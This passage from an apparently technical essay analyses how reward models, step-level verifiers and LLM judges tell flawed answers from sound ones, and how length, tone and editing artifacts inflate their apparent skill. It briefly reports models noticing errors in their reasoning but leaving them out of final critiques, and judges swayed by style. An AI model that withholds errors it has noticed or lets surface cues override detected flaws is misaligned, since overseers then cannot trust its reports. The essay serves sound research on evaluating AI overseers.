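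They trace this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of labeled solutions, 73.1% of steps but only 14.2% of complete solutions are correct, because a single bad step makes a solution count as wrong. A model trained to label each step separately learns that "correct" is usually a safe answer. GenPRM-7B, which writes out its verdicts, doesn't lean this way. It accepted only 52% of sound steps and rejected 74% of flawed ones.

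Agrawal and colleagues retrained the Qwen model on pairs of steps, one right and one wrong, that follow the same partial solution. Their method, PRISM, creates many of the wrong steps by presenting a later step from the same solution too early. The retrained model accepted 47.1% of flawed steps, down from 69.3%, and 87.3% of sound steps, down from 95.4%.

Signal detection theory can separate a change in leniency from a change in ability, as *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) does for judges of images and text. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier calculation for style classifiers, the distance between the mean scores of sound and flawed steps, in standard deviations, is

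d = z(share of sound steps accepted) − z(share of flawed steps accepted)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For the Qwen model, d is 1.18 before retraining and 1.21 after. Either value implies that the model would prefer the sound step in about 80% of random pairs. By this estimate, most of the improvement comes from stricter scoring of all steps. The true gain in ability may be larger, because the estimate uses only one threshold, and Agrawal and colleagues report a better trade-off between the two kinds of error across many thresholds.

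Leniency cancels out in best-of-2, so it can't create a gap there, but it matters when a discriminator can only accept or reject each answer. Agrawal and colleagues show that if such a discriminator accepts every sound answer and a share α of the flawed ones, best-of-N accuracy approaches p / (p + (1 − p)α) as N grows, where p is the share of sound answers. With p at one half, an α of 0.69 limits accuracy to 59%, and lowering α to 0.47 raises the limit to 68%.

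### Hedges and assertive phrasing

Confidence needs a separate test because a hedge like "reportedly" is sometimes evidence of a mistake. A useful experiment puts the same hedge in both the correct summary and the flawed one, so that the hedge gives no information about the date.

Current judges do respond to hedged and confident wording. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash review 504 scientific papers that a model had rewritten to sound more or less confident. The researchers then used word lists and simple rules to add hedges or boosters (words that stress certainty). Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three reviewers, but so did adding boosters to the hedged versions. One possible reason is that prose full of both reads badly. The papers aren't labeled as sound or flawed, so the experiment can't show whether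 wording overrides a judge's knowledge of an error.

Assertive wording can help an answer when a judge compares it with another. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two answers more assertive and measured how far this moved the outcome. The shift in probability was 0.04 to 0.11 under the ordinary judging procedure, 0.00 to 0.02 under a second procedure, and 0.08 to 0.14 under a third, which scores the answers on a rubric. Under the ordinary procedure, the judges' explanations also followed the assertive cue in 48% to 67% of cases, so a stated reason does not reliably show whether tone influenced the verdict.

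Boosters lowered scores in one study and assertiveness raised them in another, so we can't assume that judges favor confident answers. This matters for the design of *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), which gives every wrong answer phrases like "It is definitively established that" and every right answer phrases like "It is possible that". The test is hard if the judge favors assertive answers, because every pair is then cue-opposed. If the judge penalizes them, the test is easy, and the judge could pass without detecting any errors, much as SOLAR benefits from preferring short answers. Adding the reverse pairs, and pairs in which both answers have the same tone, would remove the ambiguity.

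Whether a judge is wrong to penalize hedges depends on how well hedges track errors in the answers it sees. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that models' confidence phrases do not reliably indicate whether their answers are right. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tried to make the phrases more informative. They ranked answers by the answering model's confidence, rewrote the least confident ones to sound unsure, and checked whether this helped three small LLM judges decide which answers were correct.

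Their measure averages the judges' accuracy over four groups, defined by whether the answer is right and whether the judge had assessed it correctly before seeing the explanation. Random guessing would score 0.5. Hedging typically improved the score by less than 0.02, and the best policy was usually to hedge everything or nothing. The models' confidence wasn't closely enough related to which answers were wrong for selective hedging to help.

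Doubts based on other evidence were more useful. When a model compared each math solution with alternative solutions and wrote the disagreements into the explanation, the measure rose by 0.024 to 0.083. Those rewrites added information, so they don't count as a change of style. A tester can check which situation applies by counting how often hedged and unhedged answers in the dataset are flawed.

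### When an edit changes more than it should

All these experiments assume that the tester changed one thing. That is hard to achieve when a language model does the editing.

#### Rewriting can repair or add errors

A model asked to rephrase the flawed summary may correct the bridge's opening date without flagging the change, leave out the sentence containing it, or introduce a new mistake. A discriminator that tracks flaws perfectly will then appear to respond to style. If 4% of rewrites introduce an error and each error lowers the score by 0.8, the average score falls by about 0.03, which is as large as most of the drops Tiwari and colleagues found for rewording.

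A rewrite can also hide a flaw without correcting it. Zhu and colleagues rewrote explanations in simpler language and kept the final answers. On grade-school math, this lowered their measure by 0.058 to 0.080 for all three answering models, possibly because the simplification removed steps where the judges could have noticed the mistake. RM-Bench's concise answers carry the same risk, since a summary of a flawed solution may keep the incorrect result but leave out the step that contains the error.

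To check the edits, someone who doesn't know which version was flawed relabels each rewritten answer by comparing it with the article, or a program recomputes the result. For a planted error, code can also confirm that the wrong phrase is still there. The sample of edits checked should be random, because choosing edits by how much they changed the score can bias the results. *Reward Under Attack* used GPT-4o to check all the edits, but people reviewed only those that had changed the score by more than 0.5. Such a review can remove rewordings that the model did respond to strongly. It also misses planted errors that failed and left the solution correct, because they change the score little, and these are then counted as errors the model missed.

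#### Inserted flaws leave traces

One of the sentences that *Reward Under Attack* adds to a solution states that the calculation will assume two numbers, a and b, both exceed 20. A model could penalize the sentence because it sounds tacked on, but a model may be right to ignore it if the calculation never uses the assumption. In the chat part of RM-Bench, the extra length of the detailed flawed answers may come from the prompt that inserted the errors. Other benchmarks also contain traces of how their answers were produced. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), the preferred math answers in the original RewardBench often put the result in a box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer".

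Agrawal and colleagues avoided synthetic edits partly because a model may learn to exploit the artifacts they leave. They instead used later steps from the same solution. This removes the traces of editing but may create another cue, since a step that gives the final answer looks out of place near the beginning.

The simplest check is to make a harmless edit of the same kind, such as inserting an assumption that is true but just as clumsy. If the score falls just as far, the model is responding to the insertion, not to a flaw. The tester can also run the surface classifiers described earlier on edited and unedited answers.

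A stronger check edits in both directions. Let f be the effect of the flaw and t the penalty for any trace of editing. Inserting a flaw in a sound answer changes the score by −f − t, and repairing a flawed answer changes it by f − t. Half the difference between the two changes gives f:

f = (change after repair − change after insertion) / 2

If insertion lowers the score by 0.5 and repair raises it by 0.1, then the flaw's effect, f, is 0.3 and the effect of the editing trace, t, is 0.2. A tester who only inserted flaws would overestimate the flaw's effect by two thirds. The calculation assumes that insertions and repairs leave equally noticeable traces, so the same editor should make both, with edits of similar size.

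#### Small edits may be unlike natural mistakes

When a model makes a mistake in the second line of a solution, it usually carries the wrong number through the remaining lines. An editor who changes only the second line leaves the rest correct, so the solution contradicts itself. A discriminator could catch the planted error from this contradiction and still miss a natural error. The tester can reduce this problem by having a model continue the solution from the planted error, so the later steps follow from it.

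RM-Bench provides weak evidence that natural errors are harder to detect than planted ones. When both answers had the same style, the ordinary Gemma 2 9B reward model chose correctly in 73% of chat pairs, where the errors were planted, but in only 61% of math pairs and 52% of code pairs, where GPT-4o had made the errors itself. The difference in subject could also explain the gap.

Natural mistakes also depend on which model makes them. Zhu and colleagues followed Tulu 3.1 8B through successive stages of training. On grade-school math problems, they looked at wrong answers that the judges had at first accepted. After reading the explanation, the judges rejected 72% of these when Tulu had learned only from example answers, but 60% after it had also been trained on preferences. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the later training made wrong explanations more convincing.

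The tester can check this by comparing accuracy on edited pairs with accuracy on natural ones, in the same subject and from the model whose answers the discriminator will judge. To build the natural pairs, the tester can sample many answers to each question and match a sound one with a flawed one of similar length, format and tone. The match will never be perfect, so edited pairs are still needed to show that the flaw itself affects the verdict. If a discriminator does well on edited pairs but near chance on natural ones, its success with planted errors is little evidence of how well it will judge the answers people will use it on.

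## Asking the discriminator where the error is

Changing the date and the style separately can show that a verdict depends on the date, but the verdict is still a single number. The model might score an answer with the wrong date lower and still be unable to tell a person that the date is wrong. The obvious next test is to ask for a critique, but a critique that doesn't mention the date doesn't show that the model lacks the information. The model may have described another flaw or left this one out as unimportant.

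Easier questions remove much of this ambiguity. The tester can ask which step is wrong, which words are wrong, which flaw from a list the answer has, or which of two edits fixes it. An answer's overall length or tone may suggest that it is flawed, but doesn't show where the flaw is.

### Correct verdicts with bad critiques

A tester might hope to skip these questions and assume that a correct verdict comes with a good critique, as CriticBench does. *RealCritic* reports a check of that assumption. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critiqued solutions to competition math problems from CriticBench, and graduate students in science and engineering judged the critiques. The paper gives only percentages. The smallest sample that would produce them is 123 critiques, with these counts:

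| | Students rated the critique high quality | Students rated it low quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 68 (55.3%) | 32 (26.0%) | 100 (81.3%) |
| Wrong verdict | 18 (14.6%) | 5 (4.1%) | 23 (18.7%) |

So 32% of the critiques with a correct verdict either missed the real error in a flawed solution or objected to a step in a sound one. The paper doesn't separate the two cases, so the failure rate on flawed solutions alone could be higher or lower than 32%.

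The bottom row is less informative than it seems, because when the verdict was wrong, the students were to rate a critique as low quality only if its analysis contradicted its verdict. A critique that was wrong throughout therefore counted as high quality.

### Four easier questions

| Question | A correct response to the flawed bridge summary | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence or step is the first wrong one? | The sentence with the opening date | 1/k for k sentences |
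| Which words are wrong? | "1913" | Depends on how much text the model marks |
| Which of these m flaws does the answer have? | "The opening date is too early" | 1/m |
| Which of two edits repairs the answer? | Changing "1913" to "1931", not "crosses" to "spans" | 1/2 |

In this test, the model has to identify the first wrong step, because later steps often inherit its error. A process reward model doesn't need to be prompted, since the first step it scores below a threshold counts as its answer. When solutions differ in length, chance accuracy is the average of 1/k across solutions, where k is the number of steps in each. If half have 4 steps and half have 12, chance is 1/6, not the 1/8 that the average length of 8 would suggest. Errors may also cluster late in solutions, so the tester should check how often always choosing the same position would be right.

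A model asked to mark the faulty words in a summary will always include the error if it marks the whole summary. This is a practical concern because the judges in Kumar and colleagues' study flagged so much error-free text. Even a ten-word span placed at random in a 100-word summary has about an 11% chance of covering a particular word near the middle. Researchers can account for this by comparing the model's marks with random spans of the same length, or by dividing the number of words that both the model and the expert marked by the number that either marked.

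When the discriminator picks the flaw from a list, the wrong options have to be plausible, or it can choose correctly without checking the summary. A good design uses four versions of the summary, each with a different flaw, and offers the same four options for all of them, so a model that ignores the summary scores 25%. Including some summaries without flaws and a "none of these" option shows whether the model reports a flaw in every summary.

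**A choice of repairs** suits reward models that return only a score, because the tester can compare the scores of the two edited summaries. Since both are edited, traces of editing are less of a problem than in a comparison with the original. The tester should also try changing "1913" to "1923", in case the model scores any new date higher.

*RealCritic* uses a more demanding repair test, in which the model writes a critique and then a corrected solution, and is scored only on the corrected final answer. A model can pass this test by solving the problem afresh. Llama 3.1 70B repaired 85.3% of flawed solutions to grade-school problems but only 18.7% on an olympiad benchmark. When it worked from scratch, it solved 93.4% of the grade-school problems and 31.1% of the olympiad problems. A model may therefore fail to repair a solution because the problem is too hard for it, rather than because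 it missed the error. The researchers tried to prevent fresh solutions through the prompt, and in a check of 100 responses, 98% followed the required procedure. But a model can follow the procedure and still take the answer from its own solution.

These questions can reveal knowledge that a critique leaves out. A model whose critique mentions only the missing cost might still mark "1913" when asked which words are wrong. That would meet the location standard, one of the five levels of evidence set out earlier.

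Asking a model where an error is can help it find the error, and some ways of asking help more than others. If the error is a wrong date, a direct question about the date or a list of possible flaws can point the model to it, while asking for the first wrong sentence reveals only that there may be an error. The tester should therefore get the model's verdict first, then ask for the location, and offer lists of flaws and repairs in separate runs.

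### Correcting for lucky guesses

In an invented example, a discriminator judges 200 five-step solutions, of which 100 are sound and 100 have one wrong step. It rejects 80 of the flawed solutions and 20 of the sound ones, so its verdict accuracy is 80%. It names the wrong step in 48 of the 80 flawed solutions it rejects, so its location accuracy given a correct verdict is 60%.

Some of those 48 answers will be luck. Suppose the model knows the location in a share K of cases and otherwise guesses, with a chance c of being right. Its location accuracy L is then K + (1 − K)c, which gives

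K = (L − c) / (1 − c)

With five equally likely steps, c is 0.2 and K is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5. By this estimate, the model can locate the error without guessing in 40 of the 80 cases and gets 8 of the other 40 right by chance.

The same correction applies to the verdicts. The model rejects 20% of sound solutions, so it would presumably reject some flawed ones without detecting anything. If it detects something in a share D of the flawed solutions and rejects 20% of the rest, then 0.8 = D + 0.2(1 − D), and D is 0.75. The model therefore responds to something in 75 of the 100 flawed solutions but can locate the error in only about 40. In the other 35, it may have responded to a surface cue, or it may have detected a real flaw that it couldn't locate.

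The estimate of K is sensitive to the chance level, c. If half the errors were in step 4, a model could get 50% by always naming that step, and K would be only 20%, or 16 of the 80 cases. The small sample also makes K uncertain. With 48 successes out of 80, the 95% confidence interval for L runs from about 49% to 71%, so K could be from 37% to 63% even with c at 20%.

It is also worth asking the model where the error is in the 20 flawed solutions it accepted. If it names the step with the error more often than chance, it has information about the error that its verdict didn't reflect. Asking the same question about sound solutions shows which steps it tends to name when there is no error.

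### Datasets with marked errors

Location tests need answers in which somebody has already marked the error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, provide five such datasets. For each, they also measured how often a second reader identified the same error as the reference annotation:

| Dataset | What the annotations record | Second reader's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA: 95 math and science problems | The step with a planted error | 92.6% (a model) |
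| GPQA Diamond Plus: 191 advanced science questions | The first wrong step in a deceptive solution | 73.8% (a model) |
| Adversarial MedQA: 222 medical exam questions | What is wrong with GPT-4's argument | 34.4% (a clinician) |
| CELS: 452 arguments on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | Every faulty sentence, with reasons | 58.7% to 86.7% (experts) |
| Python650: 648 programming problems | What is wrong with an argument about a program | 59.6% (experts) |

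On the top two datasets, the second reader was a language model that was given both the correct and the flawed solution. Even so, it disagreed with the annotators on a quarter of the GPQA errors. On the medical questions, a practicing clinician's account of the error matched the reference only about a third of the time, so a model with the same score may know as much about the errors as a doctor does. Without a figure like this, a tester can't tell whether a low score reflects ignorance. Datasets where experts largely agree, such as the Lojban and surgery parts of CELS, are better suited to this test.

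Recchia and colleagues scored the verdict separately from the account of the error, and used a Claude model to judge whether two accounts matched. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o gave verdicts about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini but was much worse at identifying the first error. Although all three models are now old, the result shows that two discriminators with similar verdict accuracy can differ greatly in the information they can provide about the error.

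One subset of Python650 contains arguments that reach the right conclusion about a program for the wrong reasons. Models did much worse at finding the faults in these arguments. But the experts' agreement also fell, from 59.6% to 26.4%, so unclear annotations may account for much of the models' decline.

### When the final answer is right

In math, a discriminator can often recognize a flawed solution by its final answer. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, removed this signal by spoiling the reasoning in correct solutions while keeping the right answer. They did this in four ways:

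- They removed a necessary fact from the question, so that the solution relies on a number from nowhere.
- They shuffled the steps.
- They deleted an essential step.
- They had Gemini 3 Flash replace the argument with a circular one.

This produced 1,001 solutions, which the researchers checked by hand. For comparison, they used 861 original solutions and 861 in which Gemini had made a plausible mistake and reached a wrong answer. They tested three process reward models and Jev, a model that grades a whole solution at once. They counted each of the two Qwen process reward models as rejecting a solution if it scored any step below 0.5.

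| Solution | Correct verdict | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reasoning, right answer | Accept | 79.3% | 79.3–89.8% |
| Invalid reasoning, right answer | Reject | 67.8% | 41.6–67.8% |
| Invalid reasoning, wrong answer | Reject | 93.8% | 69.5–93.8% |

A discriminator that checked only the final answer would reject every solution in the bottom row and none in the middle one. If it judged only the reasoning, and the flaws were equally easy to spot, it would reject the same share of solutions in both rows. The Qwen model falls between these two cases, with rejection rates that differ by 26 percentage points. Invalid reasoning and wrong answers usually occur together in ordinary test sets, so some of the apparent error detection there may come from recognizing wrong answers.

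#### Other explanations for the difference

The two groups of flawed solutions contain different kinds of flaw. Gemini's wrong solutions include miscalculations, such as one that subtracts 3,000 from 18,000 and gets 12,000. Shuffling or deleting steps leaves every remaining calculation correct. A discriminator that only rechecked arithmetic would therefore show the same pattern, even if it didn't use the final answer at all. The type of flaw matters, because the Qwen model rejected 91% of the circular solutions but only 49% of those with a missing step, although both kinds reach the right answer.

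Chance here is the rate at which the model rejects sound solutions, which is 20.7%. Sun and colleagues describe 49% as close to chance, but it is more than twice that rate, so the model does respond to many of the missing steps. The lowest figure for any model was 18%, which is within the 10% to 21% range for how often these models reject sound solutions.

Some of the labels are also debatable. In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The spoiled solution says that 40 miles remain after his first stop, so he travels 25 miles between stops. It leaves out the step 40 − 15 = 25, which many teachers would forgive. The 195 people who graded a sample of the easier problems were also close to chance on missing steps. Overall, though, they correctly judged 74.5% of the flaws in solutions with right answers, compared with 80.3% in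 solutions with wrong answers. That drop is much smaller than the Qwen model's, so the flaws can't simply be too subtle to notice.

The timing of the scores is also evidence against the simplest version of the final-answer explanation. On solutions with wrong answers, the lowest score so far fell below 0.5, on average, before the halfway point. The model scores each step using only the text up to that step, so the final answer usually wasn't in its input yet.

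The discriminator might still have learned to predict whether the answer would be right. Developers often label a training step by having a language model continue the solution from that step many times and counting how many continuations reach the right answer. A strong model can fill in a missing step or reorder shuffled ones and still get the answer right, so the flawed step gets a good label. Sun and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause. Another is that the models judge each step too much in isolation, which would also fit Skywork's model missing most unjustified assumptions in *Reward Under Attack*. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes.

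#### Changing only the final answer

A better comparison keeps the reasoning fixed. Sun and colleagues did this with four open-weight reasoning models used as judges, though not with process reward models. They took flawed solutions that a judge had wrongly accepted and added 1 to a number in the final answer. This reversed 50.5% to 87.3% of the verdicts, depending on the judge, so the correct final answers had contributed to the wrong acceptances.

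But the edit also adds a flaw, since the answer no longer matches the reasoning or the problem, so a reversed verdict doesn't mean the judge has detected what was wrong with the reasoning. In one case, a judge had accepted a circular simplification of an algebraic expression. After the edit changed the answer's leading coefficient from 21 to 22, the judge rejected the solution because of the coefficient and still didn't flag the circular argument. Asking the judge where the error is would reveal this, because it would point to the last line.

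Newer judges do better but still miss flawed reasoning more often when the final answer is right. Sun and colleagues had nine reasoning models grade the solutions, with instructions to penalize flawed reasoning. All nine rejected at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. When the answers were right, they rejected between 25.2% (OpenAI's o1, an older model) and 83.4% (Claude Fable 5) of the flawed solutions.

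A model that accepts a flawed solution may still have information about the flaw. The open-weight GPT-oss-20B rejected only 22.8% of the solutions whose steps had been shuffled, but a probe on its internal states detected 84.0% of them. The probe may have detected something superficial, such as a solution that ends mid-calculation. Asking the model which step is out of place would be a more direct test.

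### Right about the bug, wrong about the reason

Security work has the same problem, and a wrong account of a bug can lead an engineer to write a patch that doesn't fix it. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) had four models examine 64 pairs of functions. One function in each pair had a use-after-free bug, in which a program uses memory it has already released, and the other was the patched version. The models' verdicts were right 46% to 60% of the time, but their recall of the correct type of vulnerability was 3% to 16%.

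In a larger experiment with five types of bug, six models had to record their reasoning in a fixed format, listing the variables, the memory operations and the resulting changes step by step. An automated auditor checked each record against the code and for internal consistency. These are the shares of records that failed each check:

| Problem in the record | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
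| Wrong or missing variables and operations | 51% | 48% |
| An operation missing from the step-by-step trace | 31% | 31% |
| A change that doesn't match the code | 39% | 39% |
| A conclusion that conflicts with the rest of the record | 64% | 59% |

The records behind correct verdicts were no better than those behind wrong ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that a correct verdict does not guarantee correct reasoning, which is clearly true of these models.

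The same may not be true of a more accurate discriminator. Suppose a model knows the answer for some of the functions and tosses a coin for the rest. It needs to know only 20% of the answers to be right 60% of the time, in which case two thirds of its correct verdicts are lucky. If the models in the larger experiment were about this inaccurate, we would expect the reasoning behind their right and wrong verdicts to look similar. Some of the problems may also be mistakes in filling out the record that didn't affect the verdict.

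In the paper's opening example, a model correctly reports a use-after-free bug but places it on the wrong line, because a misleading comment suggests that an earlier function has already released the memory. The model would pass a test that asked it to choose the type of bug from a list, but fail one that asked for the line.

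## Recalculating the gap once the cues are accounted for

If a discriminator relies partly on length or tone, the tester has to work out how much of the gap remains without those cues. When the discriminator picks a sound answer only because it is longer, its lead over the critiques grows, because a critique can't validly cite length as the flaw. To remove this effect, the tester sorts the pairs by whether the cue favors the sound answer or the flawed one, as RM-Bench does, and scores both the discriminator and the critiques on each group.

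### A worked example

In this invented test, a discriminator and a critique procedure judge the same 100 pairs, each with one sound and one flawed answer. The discriminator tends to pick longer answers, and the sound answer is longer in 70 pairs.

| | Cue-aligned (70 pairs) | Cue-opposed (30 pairs) | All 100 pairs | Both groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 63 right (90.0%) | 12 right (40.0%) | 75% | 65.0% |
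| Critiques | 46 right (65.7%) | 19 right (63.3%) | 65% | 64.5% |
| Gap in points | 24.3 | −23.3 | 10 | 0.5 |

The last column averages the two groups' percentages to estimate how each procedure would do if the longer answer were the sound one exactly half the time. With this average, the gap shrinks from ten points to half a point.

In best-of-2, the choice matters only in mixed pairs, which have one sound answer and one flawed one. If half of all answers are sound, half of the pairs are mixed and a quarter contain two sound answers, so accuracy is 25% plus half the accuracy on mixed pairs. Before reweighting, that is 62.5% for the discriminator and 57.5% for the critiques. After reweighting, it is 57.5% for the discriminator and 57.3% for the critiques.

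The original figures are accurate. A developer who uses this discriminator on answers from the same source will judge 62.5% of them correctly. Reweighting matters for the claim that the discriminator has information about flaws that the critiques leave out.

A hundred pairs are too few for either conclusion. If the two procedures' results are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points for the original gap and about 14 for the reweighted one. But both procedures judge the same pairs, so their results may not be independent, and a tester should resample whole questions to get a proper interval. Reducing the margin to two points would take roughly 5,000 pairs with this mix.

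### Estimating how often the discriminator recognises the flaw

A simple model turns these accuracies into an estimate of recognition. Suppose the discriminator recognises the flaw in a share k of pairs and then always picks the sound answer. In the other pairs, it picks the answer that the cue favours with probability a, where 1 means that it always follows the cue and 0.5 means that it guesses. Accuracy is then

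aligned = k + (1 − k)a

opposed = k + (1 − k)(1 − a)

Adding the two lines eliminates a:

k = aligned + opposed − 1

For the discriminator, k is 0.90 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.30. For the critiques, it is 0.657 + 0.633 − 1 = 0.29. The first equation then gives a = 0.86 for the discriminator and a = 0.52 for the critiques. So the two recognise flaws about equally often, but when they miss the flaw, the discriminator usually follows length, while the critique procedure does so only about half the time.

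Since k is twice the equally weighted accuracy minus one, it contains no new information, but it helps to interpret changes. When Wang and colleagues debiased their Gemma 2 9B reward model, k stayed at 0.30 and a fell from 0.82 to 0.62.

Psychologists have used this arithmetic for decades. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, reviews the process dissociation procedure, which Larry Jacoby published in 1991 to separate deliberate recollection from a feeling of familiarity. The procedure compares a condition in which recollection and familiarity lead to the same response with one in which they conflict. *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets* applies it to a task in which people see a face and then tell a gun from a tool. The estimate of control is the share of correct responses when stereotype and object agree, minus the share of errors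 when they conflict. This is the formula for k, because the error rate is one minus the accuracy.

### How the estimate fails

#### A cue that the tester missed

The model counts any success that the known cue doesn't explain as recognition. Suppose a discriminator never detects a flaw, but picks the longer answer in half the pairs and the one with the calmer tone in the other half. If the calmer answer is the sound one in 80% of both the aligned and the opposed pairs, the discriminator gets 50% + 40% = 90% of the aligned pairs right and 0% + 40% = 40% of the opposed ones. These are the accuracies in the worked example, so a k of 0.30 is compatible with no recognition.

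When several cues are known, the tester can combine them by training a surface classifier and calling a pair aligned if the classifier picks the sound answer. This helps only with cues the classifier can detect.

#### Flaws that are harder to see in one group

In the worked example, the flawed answer is the longer one in every opposed pair, so the flaw may be harder to find there. The flaws may also differ in kind, since a short summary is more likely to leave something out and a long one has more room for a wrong date. If recognition differs between the groups, the formula gives

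estimated k = (1 − a) × k in aligned pairs + a × k in opposed pairs

Because a is 0.86, the estimate mostly reflects the opposed pairs. A discriminator that recognises 60% of flaws in aligned pairs and 25% in opposed pairs would still get an estimate of 0.30. Planting the same error in both a long and a short version of each answer reduces this problem.

The cue may also pull harder in one group than in the other. Studies of people give some reason to worry about this. In a flanker task, a person responds to a central symbol while trying to ignore its neighbours, and matching neighbours can help more or less than conflicting ones hurt. *Decomposing delta plots* says this could mean the automatic pull is unequal, though changes in the controlled process could also explain it. If a discriminator that misses the flaw follows the cue in 86% of aligned pairs but only 76% of opposed ones, a true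 k of 0.30 would be estimated as 0.37.

#### A cue that outvotes real knowledge

In the k model, the cue matters only when the discriminator misses the flaw. But a reward model produces one score, and a bonus for length can outweigh a penalty for an error it has detected. When that happens, k underestimates how much information the discriminator has about flaws.

One obvious alternative is that the discriminator follows the cue in a fixed share of pairs, whatever it has detected. That share equals aligned accuracy minus opposed accuracy, or 0.5 here, so the discriminator must be right on 80% of the remaining pairs to reach 40% on opposed pairs. The other is that the cue adds a constant to a normally distributed difference in scores. The table shows the expected accuracy of the two procedures on pairs of equal length under each model.

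| How the cue works | Discriminator | Critiques | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters only when the flaw goes unrecognised | 65.0% | 64.5% | 0.5 |
| Adds to the score | 69.6% | 64.5% | 5.1 |
| Overrides everything in some pairs | 80.0% | 64.9% | 15.1 |

The same 100 results therefore fit a corrected gap anywhere from half a point to 15 points. We can choose between the models by measuring the discriminator's accuracy on pairs whose answers match on the cue. The six RM-Bench reward models listed earlier all did 3 to 7 points better on same-style pairs than their average over easy and hard pairs, as we would expect if style sometimes outweighs a detected flaw. Equal weighting probably understates what such models detect, provided no hidden cue is helping them.

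Jacoby's work suggests another check, because he looked for changes that affect one estimate and leave the other alone. According to Balota, across 20 studies the manipulations changed the estimate of recollection by 0.24 on average and that of familiarity by 0.002. Critics and defenders still dispute some exceptions, including an experiment in which more study time raised recollection but lowered familiarity. To apply this check to a discriminator, the tester can pad the longer answer in each pair with harmless text, which should raise a and leave k unchanged. If k falls, the added length is either outweighing the flaw in the discriminator's judgment or making the flaw harder to detect.

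### Why subtracting the cue's accuracy doesn't work

It is tempting to skip all this and subtract. In the worked example, a rule that always picks the longer answer is right in 70% of pairs, and the discriminator is right in 75%, so the discriminator seems to add five points of real knowledge. But very different discriminators produce the same five points:

| Discriminator | Aligned | Opposed | All pairs | Minus 70% | k |
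|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises half the flaws and otherwise guesses | 75% | 75% | 75% | 5 | 0.50 |
| The worked example | 90% | 40% | 75% | 5 | 0.30 |
| Recognises a sixth of the flaws and otherwise always follows length | 100% | 17% | 75% | 5 | 0.17 |

Subtraction assumes that the discriminator fully uses the cue and that its knowledge adds to what the cue provides. The discriminator in the first row doesn't use length, so there is nothing to subtract. In the last row, recognition adds little because it can raise accuracy only in the 30 pairs where length is misleading. Subtraction would give minus five points for the critiques, which are at 65%, although their k is 0.29. Using a trained classifier instead of a simple length rule makes the error worse, because the classifier may use cues that the discriminator doesn't.

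### Correcting the critique side too

#### A checker rewards lucky guesses

Saunders and colleagues point out that the outside check on critiques in best-of-2 lets the model try critiques it has little confidence in.

The advantage can be large. Suppose every answer has four sentences, and each flawed answer has one wrong sentence. A critic that knows nothing about the flaws and objects to a random sentence makes a valid objection to a quarter of the flawed answers and to none of the sound ones. If a perfect checker judges the objections, and a coin toss settles the pairs where neither is valid, this critic picks the sound answer in 25% + 37.5% = 62.5% of mixed pairs, almost the 65% in the worked example.

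With a perfect checker, k for the critiques is the share of flawed answers that receive a valid one. If a quarter would have received one by luck, the usual correction for guessing leaves (0.29 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.05. The discriminator's k is 0.30, so the checker would have masked a substantial gap. Naming the correct date by luck is much harder than pointing to the right sentence, but a stock objection can easily be accepted by luck. In one of the samples from Saunders and colleagues, a labeler accepted "The answer could give more detail" as a critique of a summary. A tester can estimate the effect of luck by attaching each critique to a different answer and counting how often the checker still accepts it.

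This bias probably explains some of the negative gaps on the synthetic tasks. But Saunders and colleagues hadn't trained those models to judge critiques, and they didn't test the explanation by having a model do the checking. They expect the effect to shrink as models improve, and they regard any that remains as a real advantage of having a person involved.

#### One critique understates what the model can say

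Asking only once creates the opposite bias. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had models audit Python functions that all passed the visible tests, though some failed hidden ones. The main auditor flagged 10.7% of the defective functions in a single reading and 30.0% in at least one of eight readings.

The extra readings also produce false alarms. If an auditor flags a share r of defective answers and f of correct ones, and a coin toss settles ties, the auditor picks the correct answer in 1/2 + (r − f)/2 of mixed pairs. The last column below applies this formula to Dong's figures. The scientific code comes from a second study, in which the auditor saw no tests.

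| Code | Readings | Defective flagged | Correct flagged | Implied accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% | 57.0% |
| Python functions | 20, from three groups of auditors | 48.2% | 36.0% | 56.1% |
| Scientific code | 1 | 61.7% | 19.8% | 71.0% |
| Scientific code | 8 | 72.8% | 36.0% | 68.4% |

A flag counts here even if its stated reason is wrong. More readings found more defects, but on scientific code they made the auditor slightly worse at choosing between answers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports the same trade-off in an early OpenAI critic based on GPT-4. Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also invented more.

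Some flaws can't be identified from the task and the answer alone. None of the first three groups of auditors flagged 57 of the defective Python functions. Two model raters judged that for 44 of these, the specification didn't settle what the hidden tests expected. If a discriminator prefers the correct function to one of those 44, it can hardly be doing so by comparing the code with the specification.

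A critic may also find a flaw but leave it out of the final answer, as models did in *RPCBench*. *MMPCBench* (2026) gave five models flawed inputs that included images, and 46% of the errors that the models noticed in their reasoning were missing from the final response. The models were about equally good at noticing errors but differed much more in how many they reported. A tester should therefore score the reasoning as well as the final critique, and give the discriminator the same opportunity to reason so that the comparison doesn't partly reflect a difference in computation.

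### Eight critiques, and a model as the checker

Saunders and colleagues tried several versions of the critique procedure on summarization. Some use a helpfulness score, which is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether a critique is valid and helpful. This score is calculated like the critiqueability score.

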